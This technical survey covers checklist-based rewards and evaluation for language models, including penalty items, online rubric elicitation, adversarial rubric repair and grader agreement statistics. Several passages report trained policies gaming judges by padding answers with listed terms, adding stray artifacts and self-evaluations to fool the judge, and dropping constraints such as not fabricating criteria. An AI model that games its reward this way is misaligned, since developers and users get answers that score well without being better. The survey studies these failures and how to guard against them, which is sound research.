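The test favours the added item because it checks nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria and carries between a sixth and a third of the new list's total weight. The item was also more sensitive to length than to errors. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained policy's answers on this item. The failure rate rose to 82% when the researchers padded the answers with terms from the list, but only to 57% when they deleted the key sentence instead.

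Some of the evidence against summing item scores has another possible explanation. A judge that gives one overall rating can penalize rambling even if no item mentions it, so overall ratings may also do well because they fill gaps in the list. ProRubric's failure clauses add new conditions too. The least ambiguous evidence is that bundling the items in their original wording gained 8.9 points.

In the data from Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy also appears to have made up for losses on some checklist items with gains on others. After training, it satisfied constraints such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" less often, even though they were on the lists. These items held only 5% of the weight, so the policy could lose points on them and gain far more elsewhere.

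Each of the two faults also limits the fix for the other. Bundling existing items can't make the reward penalize a flaw that no item mentions, and adding an item that penalizes the flaw does little if easy items outweigh it.

### Penalty items

The easiest way to make a checklist more complete is to add the same penalty items for every prompt, as RLCF did with its universal item. When training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions, He and colleagues added extra criteria against reward hacking. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the models had been producing stray artifacts and long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

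Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF rose by 6.7 percentage points with the whole method, which combines the penalties with a trained item writer and a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts. The gain therefore doesn't show how much the penalties added, though He et al. report that ablations support each part.

Fixed penalties are easy to add, since nobody has to write them for each prompt and they make the judge's list only slightly longer. They work only against faults that the developers have already seen. In a weighted sum, they also need enough weight to offset the points from easy items, unless a single penalty sets the whole reward to zero.

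### Adding items during training

Other methods wait for the policy to misbehave and then extend the list. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this at every training step:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers, and a control policy writes another eight. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
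2. A separate model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and turns the differences into new weighted items. Its instructions ask for items that separate helpful answers from those that game the system.
3. The method merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new items, and adds them to the original list before GRPO computes the rewards.

The paper's formal argument starts from a "true" reward that is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted items. Let $g_U$ be the expected update under the true reward, $g_R$ the update under the listed items alone, and $w_I$ the weights of the unlisted items. Then

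$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\; \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the missing part of the reward can never exceed this sum. Adding a true item lowers the bound. The argument assumes, however, that quality really is a weighted sum, which is the assumption that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes. It also says nothing about items that are wrong.

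One of the paper's examples shows that risk. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the list gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues say the list ignores a useful addition in one of the answers, "This reaction is specific to CO2". That claim is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so an item that rewarded it would teach the policy a mistake.

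In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the growing lists beat fixed human-written ones by up to 8% on benchmarks that included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA. The policy also did better on a fixed set of human-written test items, so it wasn't only satisfying the items that o3-mini had added. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the method has to generate eight more answers and make eight comparisons. Adding eight items also nearly doubles the length of the general-purpose lists, which start with about ten.

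*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a research agent that searches the web and has to cite a source for every non-trivial claim. Fixed lists are especially hard to write for such an agent because the item writer doesn't know what the searches will find.

### Attacking the list before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a checklist before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a list that a language model wrote from the prompt. An attacking language model then writes an answer that should pass every item and still fail the task. For a question about the capital of France, for example, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks if the list checks only the name.

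An attack counts if the answer passes every item and a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the list, agrees that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the list that would catch the fault. RubricArmor keeps the new list only if the bad answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer finds that the valid items remain. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

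The team first tested whether the lists could pick the better of two answers. Averaged over nine test sets, lists written directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time and RubricArmor's lists 77.1%. The best competing method, ChasingTail, which refines items by comparing strong answers, reached 74.0%. The attacker has to write actual answers that pass the list and put deliberate faults in them. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote passing answers without deliberate faults. The lists grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one benchmark, so the gain came mostly from better items.

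The team then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length and the Arena-Hard scores for style.

| Source of the lists | BiGGen-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.1 | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Written from the prompt | 68.8 | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
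| ChasingTail | 71.6 | 31.9 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 72.1 | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

Across all three policies, RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons on the general benchmarks. ChasingTail narrowly led in the other two, both of which were scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the correction for length or style. This suggests RubricArmor relied less on longer or more heavily formatted answers. The evidence on reward hacking is indirect, because the experiment didn't track whether quality fell while the reward kept rising.

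RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each prompt, but it runs them only once, and more than half of the prompts stop early. Its repairs also depend on the quality judge. If that judge mistakes a valid answer for a bad one, the repaired list may penalize good answers throughout training.

The attacks look for answers that substantially fail the task, so a correct but bloated answer might not qualify. Yet bloat was the most visible fault in the policies that Mahmoud's team and the ProRubric researchers trained. RubricArmor also keeps the unweighted share of items satisfied as its reward, so an answer that fails only the newly repaired item on a list of five still earns 80%.

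## Checklists as a measuring instrument: interpretability and reproducibility

Developers also use checklists to test finished models, usually on the grounds that the scores are interpretable and reproducible. A score is interpretable if it shows which requirements the answer met, and reproducible if different graders reach the same verdicts. Neither property guarantees that the score is valid, meaning that it reflects the quality people care about.

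A checklist score can be interpretable and reproducible without measuring whether a response is useful. One prompt in *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Eight yes/no items cover these requirements. Suppose a model writes "The hotel was good" for the first five customers and "The hotel was bad" for the rest, and ends with "Five customers liked the hotel. Five did not." The reviews are useless, but the response earns 8 out of 8. That score is interpretable because each point belongs to a stated requirement, and reproducible because careful graders would rarely disagree about the counts.

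Reading the verdicts can also expose mistakes in them. In an example from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), someone mentions a rock concert so loud that seismic monitors picked it up, and a chatbot replies that it has heard this before and thinks it was really cool. Human raters gave the reply full marks for naturalness. A judge without a checklist gave it 2 out of 5 without explanation. With a checklist, the reply passed seven of eight items and failed "Does each sentence directly relate to the topic being discussed?" That verdict looks wrong, and a reader can see that it lowered the score by one item out of eight.

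### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between graders can be high by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of items at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two graders.

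In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, two people agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts. Chance would have produced about 69% agreement, so kappa was 0.82. The judge model's kappa with the two people was 0.69 and 0.64, and it erred mainly by passing items that they had failed. The paper describes slight leniency as preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models, but leniency is more dangerous than strictness in a reward.

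### Do graders agree more with a checklist?

InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 checklist items, and its score is the share of all items that a model satisfies. A model that meets three of three items on one instruction and four of eight on another scores 7/11, or 64%. Averaging the two instructions' fractions would give 75%, so two teams with identical verdicts could report different scores if they averaged them differently.

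To test reliability, Qin and colleagues had three experts grade five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with a rating from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist. They used both sets of results to judge whether each model was better than, equal to or worse than each other model. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.284 for the ratings and 0.532 for the checklist. The experts always rated first so that the checklist items couldn't influence their ratings, but seeing the answers a second time may also have helped them agree on the checklist. GPT-4's checklist verdicts matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers.

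Lee and colleagues measured agreement among 12 judge models. Their checklist for summaries had about 25 yes/no items for each quality, such as fluency, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. The table compares this checklist with G-Eval, which asks for one rating per quality. Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

| Task and judges | Alpha: rating | Alpha: checklist | Kappa: rating | Kappa: checklist |
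|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all 12 judges | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, large judges | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Summaries, small judges | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Dialogue, all 12 judges | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Dialogue, large judges | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Dialogue, small judges | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The checklist scored higher in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. In dialogue, the lead across all 12 judges is 0.39 by alpha but only 0.11 by kappa. Small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agreed poorly even with a checklist, which is a concern for developers who train with them.

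The choice of judge also mattered less with a checklist. On summaries, the judges' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 under G-Eval and from 0.41 to 0.55 under the checklist, and the standard deviation across judges fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Most of the improvement came from judges that had done badly under G-Eval, while the best one rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

Some gains in agreement come partly from giving graders fewer options. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and judge models rose by about 20 points, to a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76, when graders chose between two levels instead of three. Random guessing between equally common options would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, a difference of about 17 points.

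### HealthBench and the limits of expert agreement

HealthBench's developers compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the judge had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another physician, but physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases in the raw data, where a case is one item applied to one answer.

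Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of these splits. The item being graded explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the case multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even these problems explained little of the total disagreement, so most of it seems to depend on the particular combination of conversation, answer and item. If so, rewriting the worst items would help only a little. But the analysis covers 34 items that HealthBench calls consensus criteria, and lists written by a language model may have more bad items to fix.

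Rankings of models can stay stable even when many verdicts change. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan by replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. Compared with a plain translation, the adaptation changed 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified items, while repeating the grading changed 7.3%. Yet about 91% of model pairs kept their order across the 18 models tested (a rank correlation of 0.817). In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, the judge agreed with experts on 79% of verdicts, and rankings were consistent across judges. Averaging over many prompts cancels many of the errors. GRPO benefits less from this because it compares answers to a single prompt, using perhaps ten verdicts per answer.

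Graders can also agree on a question that the rubric leaves open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They agreed wherever the grading rules were explicit. When the rules left graders to judge the quality of the reasoning, the examiners split between two defensible readings, but the models overwhelmingly adopted the reading that most of the examiners chose. A developer who saw only the models' scores could wrongly conclude that the rules had settled the question.

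### When checklists didn't help

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judge models with six ways of writing checklists. Each judge answered the checklist items and then gave its own overall verdict. The verdict was not calculated from the answers, so the study tests only whether a checklist helps a judge.

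The team suspected that a judge model needs a checklist only when its verdict is uncertain. They had each of eight judges grade every case ten times without a checklist, and added one only if the verdicts varied enough. When judges picked the better of two answers, this selective use gave significant gains in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, all from four of the judges, including GPT-4o. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. When judges rated a single answer from 1 to 5, selective use gave no significant gain in any combination. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge.

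To find harmful items, the researchers took checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from human ratings and removed one item at a time. For about 40% of the items, removal brought the scores closer to the human ratings, though usually only slightly. The researchers then read 204 of the most harmful items and judged 87% of them reasonable. Another 10% covered too narrow a part of the answer.

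Some checklist items seem to make the judge agree less with human ratings because they ask for more than the user did. One user wanted to know which programming language a line of code was in. The human rating and the judge's rating without a checklist were both 5. The checklist asked whether the response recognised the `printf` function and the syntax style as typical of C. With this checklist, the judge's rating dropped.

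An item's wording doesn't always explain whether it is helpful or harmful. For a request to make an email more professional, three checklists contained two identically worded items, one on whether the subject line was relevant and one on whether the tone stayed professional. Both items counted as helpful in two of the checklists and harmful in the third. The difference must have come from the rest of the list or from chance.

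The human ratings may also be wrong. The 1-to-5 ratings in this study come from InFoBench, where the experts agreed only weakly with each other (kappa of 0.284). If an expert doesn't notice that a response misses a requirement, a checklist item that tests for that requirement will move the judge's score away from the expert's. Furuhashi and colleagues also conclude that human evaluation needs clearer criteria.

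### Finding and rewriting ambiguous items

Disagreement is more useful when someone reads the explanations behind it. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) did this with a 21-item checklist for how well scientific papers report statistical models that group people by how they change over time. Five language models graded 38 papers on post-traumatic stress, and the team compared each verdict with an existing expert one. Average agreement per item ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%.

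The team then looked at what the language models had accepted on the worst items.

| What the item asked for | What the language models accepted | What the expert required | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases per group, for all statistical models tested | Numbers for some of them | Numbers for all of them | Split into one item on the final model and one on all models |
| Information about the distribution of the variables | Basic descriptive statistics | Evidence about distributional assumptions | Added examples of suitable tests |
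| Plots of the average trajectories, for each statistical model | One plot | A plot for each | Dropped |

In the first and third rows, a judge passes a compound item after finding only part of it, which is the mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found most often in training judges.

Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.41 with the old checklist to 0.60 with the new one. Part of this gain comes from dropping four troublesome items. The team converted the old expert verdicts to the new items instead of collecting new verdicts. Kappa was also about 0.60 on papers from two other fields, but there is no figure for the old checklist in those fields.

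Better agreement on items didn't always give a better overall measure. GPT-5 mini's kappa with the expert on the stress papers rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the expert's fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Dropping the items that graders disagree on could also make a checklist more reproducible but less valid. For example, a plot for each model may be worth reporting even if graders can't agree on whether a paper has one.

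### What has to stay fixed

A scalar reward model is very easy to rerun, whereas a checklist score depends on many more choices. Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that scalar models can't provide explicit, decomposable and reproducible criteria.

| What to fix | Checklist | Scalar reward model | Critique with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Items and their weights | Nothing separate from the model | Grading instructions, though the criteria can change each time |
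| Grader | Judge version and any checking programs | The exact model weights | Judge version |
| Input | Judge prompt, reference answer if any, items per call | Input format | Judge prompt and order of the answers |
| Sampling | Randomness setting and number of verdicts per item | None | Randomness setting and number of critiques |
| Conversion to a number | Aggregation, clipping, treatment of unreadable verdicts | None | Method of extracting the score |

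A checklist separates the grading standard from the grader, so another model or a person can apply the same items and see which verdicts differ. This is impossible with a scalar reward model, because its standard exists only in its weights. A free-form critique can be read, but a second critic may discuss different faults, leaving no matching verdicts to compare.

Small omissions in a paper can prevent others from reproducing its method exactly. Furuhashi and colleagues wanted to use the prompt from TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), but the paper hadn't specified the prompt's examples, so they left them out. The original checklist methods also all had their own code, prompts and scoring. The software library *AutoChecklist* (2026) addresses this problem by putting ten published set-ups and three scoring rules in one framework.

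*MARCA* (2026), a benchmark for web search, describes its evaluation in more detail than most. It names the dated version of its judge, GPT-4.1, has each model answer every question three times, and defines the score as the share of items satisfied. Naming a dated version helps only while the provider still offers it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that replacing its own judge with GPT-5.1 lowered the pass rate of every model tested. It also counts a missing or unreadable verdict as a fail, so a judge that often breaks the output format would make answers look worse than they are.

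### One checklist as both reward and test

When developers use the same checklist for training and testing, outsiders can see what was rewarded, dispute an item, and check which items improved. They can also find problems before training starts. For example, counting the items in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical lists would have shown that about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something. With a scalar reward model, the same imbalance would show up only in experiments.

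But training on the checklist changes what the score is evidence of. Before training, a model that meets all eight requirements for the hotel reviews is probably careful in other ways too, so the score is also evidence of qualities the checklist doesn't mention. If the developer then rewards those eight items, the model can learn to meet them without becoming more careful. The score is still readable and other graders can reproduce it, but it no longer provides independent evidence of quality, as in the medical experiment where coverage rose while appropriateness fell.

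Developers can get more independent evidence by keeping some items out of training. They might write ten items per prompt, train on seven and test on three. As in block dropout, near-duplicate items should stay on the same side of the split, because training on one also teaches the other. Items by the same writer are also likely to miss the same faults, so new prompts with items from other people make a harder test. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, used separate human-written items. A policy could still do well on such a test by learning habits that most checklists reward, such as adding more material.

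A second judge that had no part in training can detect undeserved credit, as Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel did. It should grade answers from throughout training. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, two of the researchers checked 664 verdicts from steps 20 to 200 and agreed with the training judge on 89.3%, but agreement could have declined near the end without being visible in that overall figure. The second judge should also grade the untrained policy. Some judges are stricter than others, so if different judges scored the policy before and after training, the change in score could partly reflect the change of judge.

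To catch faults that no item covers, developers need a comparison without a checklist. People see answers from the trained and untrained policies, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. Their choices are noisier than checklist verdicts, and length or style may influence them, but people can reject an answer for any fault they notice.

Language models are a weak substitute for people here. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected preferences from three experts on each of 100 samples. The majority vote of three judge models matched the experts' majority only 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. On narrower questions, agreement was 78–84% on whether an answer addressed the requirements but only 50–66% on whether it was clear how to carry it out. But expert evaluation is slow. InFoBench's three experts needed a total of 24 hours to grade the answers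 to 50 instructions, so a developer could run this kind of test on a few checkpoints but not at every training step.
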